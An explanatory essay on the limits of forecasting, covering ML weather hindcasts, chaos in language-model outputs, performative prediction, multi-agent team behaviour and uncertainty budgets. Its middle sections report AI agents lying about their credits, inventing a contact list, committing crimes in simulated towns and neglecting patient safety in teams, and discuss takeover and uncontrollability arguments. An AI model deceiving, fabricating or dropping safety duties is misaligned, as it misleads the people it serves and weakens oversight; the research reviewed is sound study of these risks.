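Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, seem at first to have doubled the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make two forecasts for each day of 2020, 732 in total, starting from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times for each forecast, first matching two days of weather, then extending the period by three days at a time until it reached 14.

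At ten days, the tuned forecasts had 86% less squared error than the originals, so their typical error was about 63% smaller. Each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. The researchers also tuned 61 of the forecasts against 32 days of weather, using more precise arithmetic. These stayed above the usual threshold for practical usefulness until day 27.5 and retained some skill until day 33.

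These results are hindcasts. No forecaster could have produced them at the time, because tuning the starting state requires knowing the weather that follows. Almost all of the 33 days fall within the period the researchers used for tuning. The tuning also revealed no general correction that would help much with new forecasts. On average, it strengthened the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, which other evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates. But adding this average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

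The tuned states also weren't simply more accurate descriptions of the atmosphere, since they helped a different AI model less. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, the average gain peaked at 21% after four days, compared with 62% in GraphCast at the same point. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts became worse.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a quantity starts at 10 and doubles every day, so that it reaches 80 on day three. A model that multiplies by 1.9 instead forecasts 68.6. Someone who knows the outcome can correct the forecast by raising the starting value to 11.7, but that value is 17% too high, and the forecast is right only because this error offsets the error in the multiplier. In a second model that multiplies by 2.1, the same change raises the forecast from 92.6 to 108, which more than doubles the error.

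Measurement error can therefore look like model error, and one model's forecasts aren't enough to tell them apart. Testing the tuned states in a second model helps, but doesn't fully separate the two errors. The second model, Pangu-Weather, might use only part of the tuned information, which would make the improvement in the starting states look smaller than it is. Both models also learned from ERA5, so they may share faults, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

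Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for at least 30 days, and that small eddies affect them only weakly. Their forecasts followed the real atmosphere, which contains small eddies, and they matched up to 128 later states by adjusting only the two starting states. But a tuned start can compensate for later disturbances, so the result doesn't show that a forecaster without hindsight could do the same. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to contain small eddies. PreventionWeb's *AI meets its match* describes a study by Selz and Craig which found that AI weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect.

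### Whether language models are chaotic

Even at temperature zero, two runs of a coding agent can start identically and then diverge. This looks like sensitive dependence, and several research groups have tried to find out whether it is.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied how rounding affects two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They changed the numbers that represent a prompt in tiny steps and recorded the internal state from which the model computes its next token. Most steps changed nothing because the computer rounded the difference away, but occasionally a step made the state jump. A graph of the total change has long flat stretches and sudden rises rather than the smooth exponential growth of the horizon formula.

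A jump affects the text only if it changes which token the model picks. The researchers took the prompt "The capital of France is" and altered its internal representation until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then varied the input over a very fine grid. The top token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time, and there was no clear boundary between the regions where each token ranked first.

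Islam and colleagues constructed that tie deliberately. They also tested GPT-OSS-20B on ordinary prompts, but only ten from each of two datasets. As they varied the input, the gap between the two leading tokens stayed the same to four decimal places, on average. So rounding probably changes a token only when the two leading tokens are already nearly tied. A long answer presumably contains a few such near-ties, which would explain why two runs can produce the same text for a while and then differ.

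More precise arithmetic made the jumps appear at smaller scales but didn't remove them. Averaging reduced the effect of rounding. A single estimate of the model's sensitivity in one direction was above 900, although the theoretical maximum is 615, while an average over 100 slightly varied inputs was close to 600. The researchers also suggest that rounding explains why some teams of AI agents fail on 23% to 31% of tasks. They didn't test any teams of agents, and such teams might fail for many other reasons.

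Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed whole chains of reasoning. They made tiny random changes to the internal representation of a prompt and had a small open model, with 1.5 billion parameters, write its answers at temperature zero. In about 90% of pairs, both answers began with the same tokens, and the difference between the model's internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and became part of the input for the rest of each answer, and the two answers quickly moved apart.

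The researchers also limited how many earlier tokens the model could use. With a window of only one token, the change to the prompt couldn't spread and the answers never separated. With a very short window, they separated almost immediately. At intermediate lengths they never separated, because the altered prompt left the window while the two answers were still identical. Only long windows produced the usual delayed separation. This is good evidence that attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens, carries the difference forward.

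Whether this counts as chaos depends partly on the definition. Jaca and colleagues consider it strong sensitivity to starting conditions, but they could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent because the separation comes in jumps. They suggest measuring the number of tokens before the first difference instead. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that a model's state as it writes is the whole text so far, which gets longer at every step, so the state can never repeat. Much of chaos theory, however, concerns systems whose states have a fixed number of dimensions.

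The evidence of chaos is clearer in a different kind of loop. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed back a weighted average of all possible tokens at each step, rather than a single chosen token. This average can vary smoothly. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the loop had positive Lyapunov exponents at some settings and repeated the same text at others. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped requests, which alters rounding errors, changed the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 out of 192 repeating ones. Whether rounding errors change the text can therefore depend on the settings. Jones notes that ordinary text generation is a different system.

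None of these experiments measured what happens after the text leaves the model. A change in wording often has no effect on the outcome, as the tests with varying server load showed, but occasionally it might lead to an angry post that spreads. To learn which is typical, researchers would need many copies of a firm or market that started out almost identical, and even then they would struggle to tell chaos from chance.

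### Whether chaos limits any intelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. Every forecaster starts with some uncertainty. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty grows exponentially, so even the most intelligent forecaster can't make detailed forecasts beyond some horizon. Because acting skilfully often requires forecasting the results of one's actions, extra intelligence soon stops adding much skill in very chaotic domains.

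AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a familiar kind of story, in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of the world. The paper shows convincingly that nobody could calculate such a plan in advance, because it would have to pass through many chaotic systems. AI Impacts also says that individual neurons and small networks of them can be chaotic, and that small errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. If so, even a perfect copy of a brain might soon behave differently from the original, and an AI could not manipulate someone by testing sentences on a simulation of them.

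One reply is that much of what matters isn't chaotic. This is clearly true of many intellectual tasks, such as finding a proof or a bug in a program, which don't require forecasting anything like the weather. Heninger and Johnson agree that performance well above human level is possible on many tasks. AI Impacts compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, computers play chess better than any person, and nobody can plan a pinball's path through many bounces. The disagreement is about how many important activities resemble pinball, and neither side has measured that. Manipulation may not resemble pinball. A commenter on the essay points out that ordinary people manipulate one another all the time without simulating anyone's neurons.

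AI Impacts also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's stronger claim that people helped by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence, because long-term success depends more on rules of thumb than on detailed prediction. Their evidence is that Swedish mayors, members of parliament and chief executives have lower average cognitive abilities than doctors, lawyers and economists. AI Impacts doubts the conclusion because intelligence still gives some advantage when there is chaos. The Swedish data are also weak evidence, since charm or ambition might matter more than foresight in getting those jobs.

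Another reply is that a forecaster may need only averages. Poincaré explained why chaos can even make averages easier to predict. On a roulette dial with narrow red and black sections, a tiny change in the force of the spin moves the needle from one colour to the next. The needle is therefore about as likely to stop on each red section as on the black one beside it, so the overall odds are close to even however the player tends to spin. ECMWF, the European weather centre, reports in *Living with the butterfly effect* that it can skilfully predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead, far beyond the two-week limit for daily weather.

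This reply works only if the averages are stable. Heninger and Johnson note that a chaotic system may settle into one of several long-run patterns depending on how it starts, or that its averages may drift unpredictably. A roulette dial has neither problem, but a market in which early customers attract later ones has at least the first. It would be rash to assume that the averages are easy to predict for the effects of AI on a whole industry.

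A further reply is that an agent can steer a system without forecasting it far ahead. One commenter on the essay said that anyone who knows a chaotic system well enough can steer it with arbitrarily weak nudges, but another said that nobody can control more than they can predict.

Suppose a machine could locate a pinball to within a micrometre at every bounce and correct its path with a magnet. The error would grow to only about 5 micrometres between corrections, so the machine could keep the ball in play indefinitely. If it corrected the path every six bounces, the error would reach about 1.6 cm, and if it did so every seven bounces, the error would reach 7.8 cm, which is far too much. The machine needs to predict the ball's path only until the next correction. For an agent that can keep intervening, the horizon formula gives the longest safe gap between corrections but does not limit how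 long control can last.

Steering still requires the agent to keep measuring the system and to make corrections that are quick and strong enough. Opponents may also make corrections of their own, or act at random so that nobody can anticipate them. Chaos is therefore a strong argument against a plan that depends on one remark having the right effect years later, but a much weaker one against a plan in which an AI stays involved and adjusts as it goes.

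The manager can steer the desk the same way, by reading the complaints every week and changing the agents' instructions when something goes wrong. That requires a forecast of a week or two. If the firm signs a ten-year contract it can't leave, it gives up most of its chances to make corrections, so the manager needs the long forecast.

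## Allowing for feedback between the system and its surroundings

When the manager rewrites the agents' instructions after a bad week, customers react to the new instructions, and their reactions change the next week's complaints. This is feedback, an effect of a system on its environment that returns to change the system. A forecast can also cause feedback if people act on it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, write such loops compactly. Behaviour $B_t$ depends on the population $P$ and the environment $E_t$, and the next environment depends on that behaviour:

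$$B_t = f(P, E_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = g(E_t, B_t).$$

A forecaster who treats the environment as fixed leaves out $g$. At the customer-service desk, this omission may do little harm over 4 weeks, but over a year it can let one kind of error cause the others.

Suppose that in week 1 a customer reports a damaged parcel but has no photo. By chance, the agent grants a refund, though on another run it would have asked for a photo. The customer posts the exact wording of the claim online, and in week 2 people with undamaged parcels start to use it. In the manager's model, a damage claim means a damaged parcel, which was true of nearly every claim in the trial but is now wrong. In week 3 the manager sees refunds rising and tells the agents to demand photos, so honest customers who threw away the packaging begin to complain. By week 4, customers and agents no longer behave as they did in the trial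 records, however accurate those records are. The manager could also have responded in many other ways, and customers would have reacted differently to each.

How much one lucky refund matters depends on the strength of the loop. If each successful false claim leads on average to $r$ more the following week, the expected total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

That is 2 claims if $r$ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 20 if it is 0.95. A manager who estimates $r$ as 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will forecast half the true number. If $r$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and something outside the formula has to stop the growth.

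### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out a theory of performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it later receives. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives one example where this helps predictions come true, because people click on what a recommendation system ranks highly, and another where it makes a prediction false, because drivers crowd onto the route that a traffic app recommends.

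Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use, and $\ell$ the loss. A company that keeps retraining on the latest data follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point from any start if

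$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{L},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, and $L$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, the model's influence on the data has to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model.

The desk is a one-variable example. The manager forecasts $f$ complaints, and the firm puts people on standby in proportion to the forecast. They prevent some complaints, so the actual number is $y = a + bf$ with a negative $b$. The manager then uses $y$ as the next forecast. In the table, both versions of the desk have a stable point at 200 complaints and start with a forecast of 210.

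| Round | Weak feedback, $y = 300 - 0.5f$ | Strong feedback, $y = 440 - 1.2f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 210 |
| 1 | 195 | 188 |
| 2 | 203 | 214 |
| 3 | 199 | 183 |
| 4 | 201 | 221 |
| 5 | 200 | 175 |

Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from 200 by $b$, so the forecasts settle at 200 if $b$ is between −1 and 1. With strong feedback the firm overreacts. A forecast of 221 puts so many people on standby that only 175 complaints arrive, and the firm then sends too many of those people home.

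Hardt shows that three successive forecasts are enough to find the strength of the feedback. In the strong case, $(214.4-188)/(188-210) = -1.2$, and the stable point is $(188 + 1.2 \times 210)/2.2 = 200$. The manager could forecast 200 immediately, even though the successive forecasts would never settle there on their own. The calculation assumes constant feedback and little noise. If weekly complaints vary by 14 through chance alone, differences of about 22 are too small to rely on, and the manager would have to keep each forecast in place for many weeks.

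A simpler remedy is to use older data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a broader class of problems. If the manager of the strong-feedback desk averages the last two results, the forecasts run 210, 188, 201, 206, 195, 199, 203, approaching 200. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning method converges to stability, however the data respond, if its average loss in the long run is no higher than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

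Old data can also make a model slower to adapt when it needs to change. Hardt considers a language model that a company retrains on 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model. The gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves in about seven rounds. If the company instead retrains on a growing pool of every round's text, the gap eventually shrinks as $t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

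Hardt also argues that a small stable influence can determine the long-run outcome despite strong feedback. If clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on their quality, repeated retraining will eventually rank the items by quality, because quality affects clicks in every round, while the effect of the initial ranking fades. This is compatible with the Pólya urn, where early luck has a permanent effect, because nothing in the urn corresponds to quality. Hardt's main results also assume unlimited data in each round, which removes the luck of who clicks first. In the Music Lab experiments, quality mattered, but the rankings still differed between worlds.

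A stable forecast matches the results it helps to produce, but those results can be bad. For example, a forecast of zero complaints is stable if customers have stopped complaining because it never helps.

### Why tests of one agent don't predict a team

The ten agents at the desk are also part of one another's environment. Anthropic has warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results for a group. Even knowing exactly how often individuals make each choice may not be enough to predict how a group will behave.

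In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could finish all eight of their jobs only if at least six agents sent requests to A and at least two sent them to B. Each agent's prompt contained a number. All nine members of a group saw the same number in one condition and different numbers in another, but the full set of prompts across the 24 groups was the same in both. With different numbers, one model's total requests to A were almost unchanged, at 158 of 216, but nine of the groups now had a mix of choices that let them finish every job. A group fails if all nine members choose A, so a forecaster needs to know which agents are grouped together as well as how many choose A overall.

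Teams can also neglect work that no member has been told to do. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams met business goals better than single agents on 12 tasks but behaved less well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to \$1,000 a patient. Treatment cost \$4,000 and discharge \$500. The two goals were incompatible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least \$1,445 a patient on average, and the cost limit allowed treatment for only 14.

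A single agent usually favoured safety, but a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, caught fewer cases. The share the team caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between the single agent and the team. A developer therefore can't assume that a gap measured for one model on one task will hold for other models or tasks.

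Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as another agent's problem. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anything, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements. The researchers chose the two programming tasks because earlier work had already found a gap on them, so the results probably overstate how much worse a typical team behaves.

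The customers of a desk may also have their own agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value when a single agent coordinated the jobs, and 30% when the researchers had separate agents that could talk to each other. Larger teams were more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

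Teams sometimes failed even when an agent had all the relevant information. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. When patients' details arrived over several calls, an agent eventually knew everything relevant about 80% of the patients whom Opus 5's teams failed. Stricter booking instructions raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Letting agents message each other didn't reliably help. Without messages, Opus 5's teams succeeded more often (81.0% against 69.5%), while those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra did slightly worse. Each setting needed its own remedy, so the manager would have to test the ten agents together on the firm's own cases.

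A single mistake can also spread through a group. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes a report on AI Village, a project in which several models work together on open-ended goals. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents agreed that it existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours. But in a gaming contest, agents copied one another's choice of game and scored more than they would have alone.

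### Five towns with the same rules

Most of these experiments lasted hours or less. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents and the same roles, resources and laws, and only the underlying models differed. The agents could work, talk, steal, burn buildings and vote on new laws. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

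| Underlying model | Alive after 15 days | Crime | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until all agents had died, within four days | A few proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate activity, with real dissent |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | No votes |
| All four models | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most active, but close to gridlock |

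The differences between models are very large and would have been hard to guess from the rules, which forbade theft, violence and arson in every town. The agents in the Claude town also behaved worse than the table suggests. There were 18 confirmed cases of them begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

An agent's behavior also seems to have depended on which other agents were in its town. Grok agents broke the law in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Agents running the same model also behaved differently within the mixed town, where two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes and a third committed three. The third agent had a different role and history, and either could explain the difference.

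Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the exact numbers varied but the general outcome for each set of models stayed the same. The towns' crime records also diverged within the first week. If these results hold more widely, small chance events often don't change how a town turns out, and a forecaster who knows the model and watches the first few days could predict the rest fairly well.

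However, the evidence is thin. The published figures come from one representative run per town, and "several" runs are too few to rule out other endings. Even if five runs out of five had ended alike, the chance of a different ending could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also identified the early signs after seeing how the towns ended. A proper test would give forecasters the first week's records from new towns and score their predictions. All the authors work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, and they used cheap models instead of each developer's best. A manager should still recognize that changing the desk's model could affect the outcome more than chance does with the present one.

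### A community that AI changed

Something similar happened in October 2026 to a real community of hobbyists, who had spent years on decompilation, the reconstruction of readable source code from a finished video game. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the website decomp.dev launched in 2024 to bring their projects together. Its progress bars helped motivate volunteers by showing each small contribution move a project forward.

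AI then became good at the work. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, says the site closed because AI had made decompilation too easy. The site's creator gave a somewhat different reason. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports complaints about "bad actors" who abuse the volunteers' open projects, and GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* blames a wave of low-effort AI work. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that some decompilation groups have given up.

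This case illustrates how a forecast can be right about a technology and wrong about its effects, though it involves only one website, and nobody can say how long the community would have lasted without AI. Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would speed up decompilation would have been right, and might reasonably have expected the community to grow as its projects finished sooner. That expectation depended on volunteers reacting to faster progress as they had before. The closure also ended the public index that a forecaster would have used to track what happened next.

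### When the destination is easier to forecast than the path

Feedback can also make the future easier to predict. An attractor is a condition or pattern that many different starting states end up in. The desk with weak feedback has one at 200 complaints. If the starting forecast is anywhere between 0 and 400, the forecast will be within 0.2 of 200 after ten rounds, so the tenth forecast is much easier to predict than the second. Unlike in a chaotic system, nearby states move closer together, and the Lyapunov exponent is negative (here $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69 a round).

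A system can also have several attractors. Suppose that a share $x$ of customers use tricks to get refunds, and that every month each customer asks three others, picked at random, and does what most of them do. The share in the next month is the chance that at least two of the three use tricks:

$$x_{t+1} = 3x_t^2 - 2x_t^3.$$

If the share starts at 45%, over the next seven months it falls to 43%, 39%, 34%, 26%, 17%, 8% and then 2%. If it starts at 55%, it rises to 98% in the same period. A forecaster who knows this rule can be almost certain that after ten years either nearly everybody or nearly nobody will use tricks.

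It is still hard to tell which side of 50% the true share is on. If it is 45%, a random survey of 100 customers will put it above half about one time in seven. The timing is even harder to forecast. Close to 50%, the distance from half grows by a factor of 1.5 each month, so if the share starts at 50.1% instead of 51%, tricks spread almost six months later.

Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving such a condition once a system has reached it. At 55%, the firm could reverse the outcome by changing the behaviour of just over 5% of its customers, but seven months later it would have to change 48%. A firm can also lock itself in by dismissing all its human staff, because it may then have nobody left who knows how to run the desk without agents.

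Some evidence suggests that large groups of agents show steady patterns. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated economy with tens of thousands of agents. Prices moved with every trade, so a plan could become impossible before an agent carried it out. Yet agents with more education tended to be wealthier, and price changes had the same broad statistical features as those in real markets, such as calm and turbulent periods that tend to persist. These price patterns help a forecaster estimate how much prices will fluctuate, but not which way they will move.

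Akkil and colleagues also call the outcomes of their five towns attractors, which goes beyond their evidence because all the towns started from the same state. Similar outcomes across repeated runs suggest that chance matters little, but to find an attractor the researchers would have to start the same model from many different states.

An attractor also lasts only as long as the rules that create it. If the firm replaces its agents with a model that detects the tricks, customers may stop using the tricks, no matter how many of their friends recommend them. A ten-year forecast based on today's attractors therefore needs an estimate of how likely such a change is.

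### Whether errors could outrun every correction

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry, argues that feedback makes it impossible to keep sufficiently advanced AI safe forever. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that acts in many domains and can modify itself. Its parts, both code and machines, affect their surroundings in countless ways. Parts whose effects help them last or get copied become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Machines also work well in conditions that people can't survive, and making them requires extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals. So over time, they argue, AGI will change the planet in ways that suit machines and kill people.

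Control would have to prevent this. Ellen writes in *Fundamental Controllability Limits* that control in practice requires detecting and modelling a system's effects, comparing them with a reference, and correcting them. Ellen and Landry hold that no such process can handle the interactions between AGI and its environment. "Long term" means for ever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice, and "safety" means only that conditions on Earth stay within the range people need to survive.

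Over a long enough time, even a very slow drift would be fatal if nobody ever corrected it. A harmful effect that grows by 2% a year is about 22% larger after ten years, but 400 million times larger after a thousand.

Working systems do detect and correct errors, usually without predicting them. A computer can store each bit three times and regularly reset all three copies to the majority value. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of flipping between resets, the majority is wrong with probability $3(0.01)^2 - 2(0.01)^3$, or about 0.03%. This is the same formula as for the customers who ask three others, and here it moves the error rate towards zero. Five copies reduce the chance to about 0.001%. The designer doesn't need to know what flips the bits or how many ways they could flip, so a vast number of possible interactions doesn't by itself prove that control must fail.

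Ellen and Landry could answer that this works only because the computer knows what kind of error to look for and the copies fail independently. Ten agents running on one model might all make the same mistake, and selection would tend to favour whatever harmful effects the controllers failed to notice. These are real weaknesses in any system of correction, but the harm in their argument has to grow until people can't survive, and a change in temperature, oxygen or toxic chemicals on that scale would be hard to miss. It is much less certain that people could still reverse it, since by then they might depend on the machines that caused it or have lost the power to switch them off. That would depend on how quickly the damage grew and who controlled the machines, and we can't determine either from the argument from complexity.

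## Finding which uncertainty can be reduced, and by what

A firm that wants a better forecast can pay for a customer survey, a longer trial, a faster simulator or a researcher's time, but it can easily spend the money on reducing an error that hardly matters. To avoid this, the forecaster can write a simple model of the outcome, assign an uncertainty to each source of error, and calculate how much each contributes to the total variance. (Variance is the standard deviation squared, and the variances of independent errors add up.) The forecaster then halves each uncertainty in turn, sees how much the total variance falls, and compares that gain with the cost. Unlike Yan and Rahal's sum, which breaks down a single error after the fact, this procedure breaks down the errors to expect in advance.

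### How climate scientists split their uncertainty

The best-known example comes from climate science. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) took temperature predictions from 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for future greenhouse-gas emissions, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 predictions. They estimated internal variability, the climate's natural fluctuations, from how far the predictions departed from their curves. They estimated model uncertainty from the differences between models under the same scenario, and scenario uncertainty from the differences between the average curves for the three scenarios.

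Each source's share of the total uncertainty changes greatly with lead time. In the first decade, internal variability makes up 40% to 60% of the total in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest part almost everywhere. By the ninth, scenario uncertainty dominates over much of the globe, though model uncertainty is still larger at high latitudes.

A funder can use these shares to estimate how much reducing one source of uncertainty would reduce the total. If internal variability is half of the total variance, cutting it by 20% lowers the total by 10%. Such a cut is feasible for the first decade, since one group had halved the error variance of its forecasts by starting its model from ocean observations. Hawkins and Sutton assumed that this benefit would fade to nothing within 20 years. Climate science can't reduce scenario uncertainty, which depends on how much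 carbon dioxide people decide to emit.

The share of uncertainty that comes from each source also depends on what is being forecast. Hawkins found that better models would narrow temperature forecasts more than rain and snow forecasts (*Quantifying the sources of uncertainty in projections of regional climate change*). Xie, Deser and colleagues expect better theory to help most in the tropics, where natural fluctuations in the atmosphere are small compared with human-caused change (*Towards predictive understanding of regional climate change*).

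This method measures how far the models disagree, which may differ from how wrong they are. If all 15 models leave out the same process, comparing them won't reveal the omission. Hawkins and Sutton say their estimates are probably lower limits. They also say progress sometimes widens the range, as it did when researchers learned more about how carbon moves between air, land and sea. Their method assumes the three sources of uncertainty don't interact.

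### The customer-service forecast, calculated

Suppose the customer-service desk now gets about 200 complaints a week and the manager expects no trend. Let $X_T$ be the natural logarithm of weekly complaints $T$ weeks from now. Logarithms turn percentage errors into sums, so that an error of 0.10 is roughly 10%. A simple model gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_T) = s_0^2 + T^2 s_g^2 + T s_e^2 .$$

The first term is measurement error. The manager knows the present level to within about 10%, so $s_0 = 0.10$. The second is error in the growth rule. The estimated weekly growth rate may be off by about one percentage point, so $s_g = 0.01$. This error repeats in the same direction every week, so after $T$ weeks it is $T$ times as large. The third is chance. Random events move the level by about 5% each week, so $s_e = 0.05$. Their effects last, so these shocks build up as in a random walk.

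| Weeks ahead | Measurement | Growth rule | Chance | Standard deviation | 95% range for weekly complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 7% | 46% | 0.15 | 150 to 267 |
| 52 | 2% | 66% | 32% | 0.64 | 57 to 702 |
| 520 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 5.3 | 0.006 to 6.8 million |

At 52 weeks, halving $s_g$ cuts the standard deviation from 0.64 to 0.46 and the top of the range from 702 complaints to 488. Halving $s_0$ lowers them only to 0.63 and 694. If the firm keeps enough people on standby to handle the top of the range, at \$20 a complaint, the better growth estimate saves about \$4,280 a week and the better count about \$160. At 4 weeks, halving $s_0$ helps more, lowering the top of the range by 15 complaints, compared with 2 for halving $s_g$.

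To compare these gains with their costs, the manager needs to know what it takes to halve $s_g$. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived almost the same formula for the cost of technologies such as solar panels and computer memory. If a forecaster estimates the growth rate from the last $m$ changes in a series, the variance of the error after $\tau$ steps is proportional to

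$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

The first term is accumulated chance, which remains even if the forecaster knows the growth rate perfectly. The second is the error in the estimated rate. The two are equal when $\tau = m$, so the second is larger once the forecast covers a longer period than the record.

In this formula $s_g = s_e/\sqrt{m}$, so the manager's figures correspond to 25 weeks of records. Halving $s_g$ takes 100 weeks of records in total, so the manager would have to wait another 75 weeks, and the forecast is for a date only 52 weeks away. Records from other firms with similar agents could help sooner, if complaints at those firms grow at about the same rate.

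Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies. At each past date, they used only the five latest yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. After they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as their formula predicts. This is good evidence that a forecast from a simple trend can include a realistic range of error. But the test somewhat favored the method, because they kept only technologies whose full record showed significant improvement, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known.

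The ten-year row shouldn't be read as a forecast. The desk handles only 10,000 conversations a week, so it can't get the 6.8 million complaints at the top of the range, and the bottom of the range is about one complaint every three years. At ten years, the model is no longer useful to the manager. The growth rule accounts for 95% of the variance, but a better estimate of the growth rate wouldn't make the range narrow enough to use, since halving $s_g$ still gives a range from less than 1 to about 52,000. The problem is the assumption that one growth rate will hold for ten years, despite new agents, customers and laws.

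The manager can estimate when this happens by comparing the model with the baseline. Suppose weekly complaints at firms of the same size vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. The model's standard deviation passes 0.8 after about 68 weeks, and from then on the average of other firms is the safer forecast. Halving $s_g$ would move that point to 116 weeks, while halving $s_0$ would move it by only about three days.

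### What chaos and steering do to the shares

The model assumes that an error, once made, neither grows nor shrinks by itself. To relax this, suppose that each week multiplies any existing deviation by $a$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_T) = a^{2T}s_0^2 + \left(\frac{a^T-1}{a-1}\right)^{2}s_g^2 + \frac{a^{2T}-1}{a^2-1}\,s_e^2 ,$$

which becomes the earlier formula as $a$ approaches 1.

In a chaotic system $a$ is above 1. If deviations double every 26 weeks, $a$ is about 1.027, and the standard deviation at 52 weeks rises from 0.64 to 1.44. The share due to measurement rises from 2% to 8%, because the oldest errors have had the longest time to grow. The share is still small, though descriptions of the butterfly effect might suggest otherwise, because chaos also amplifies each week's luck and each week's error in the growth rule.

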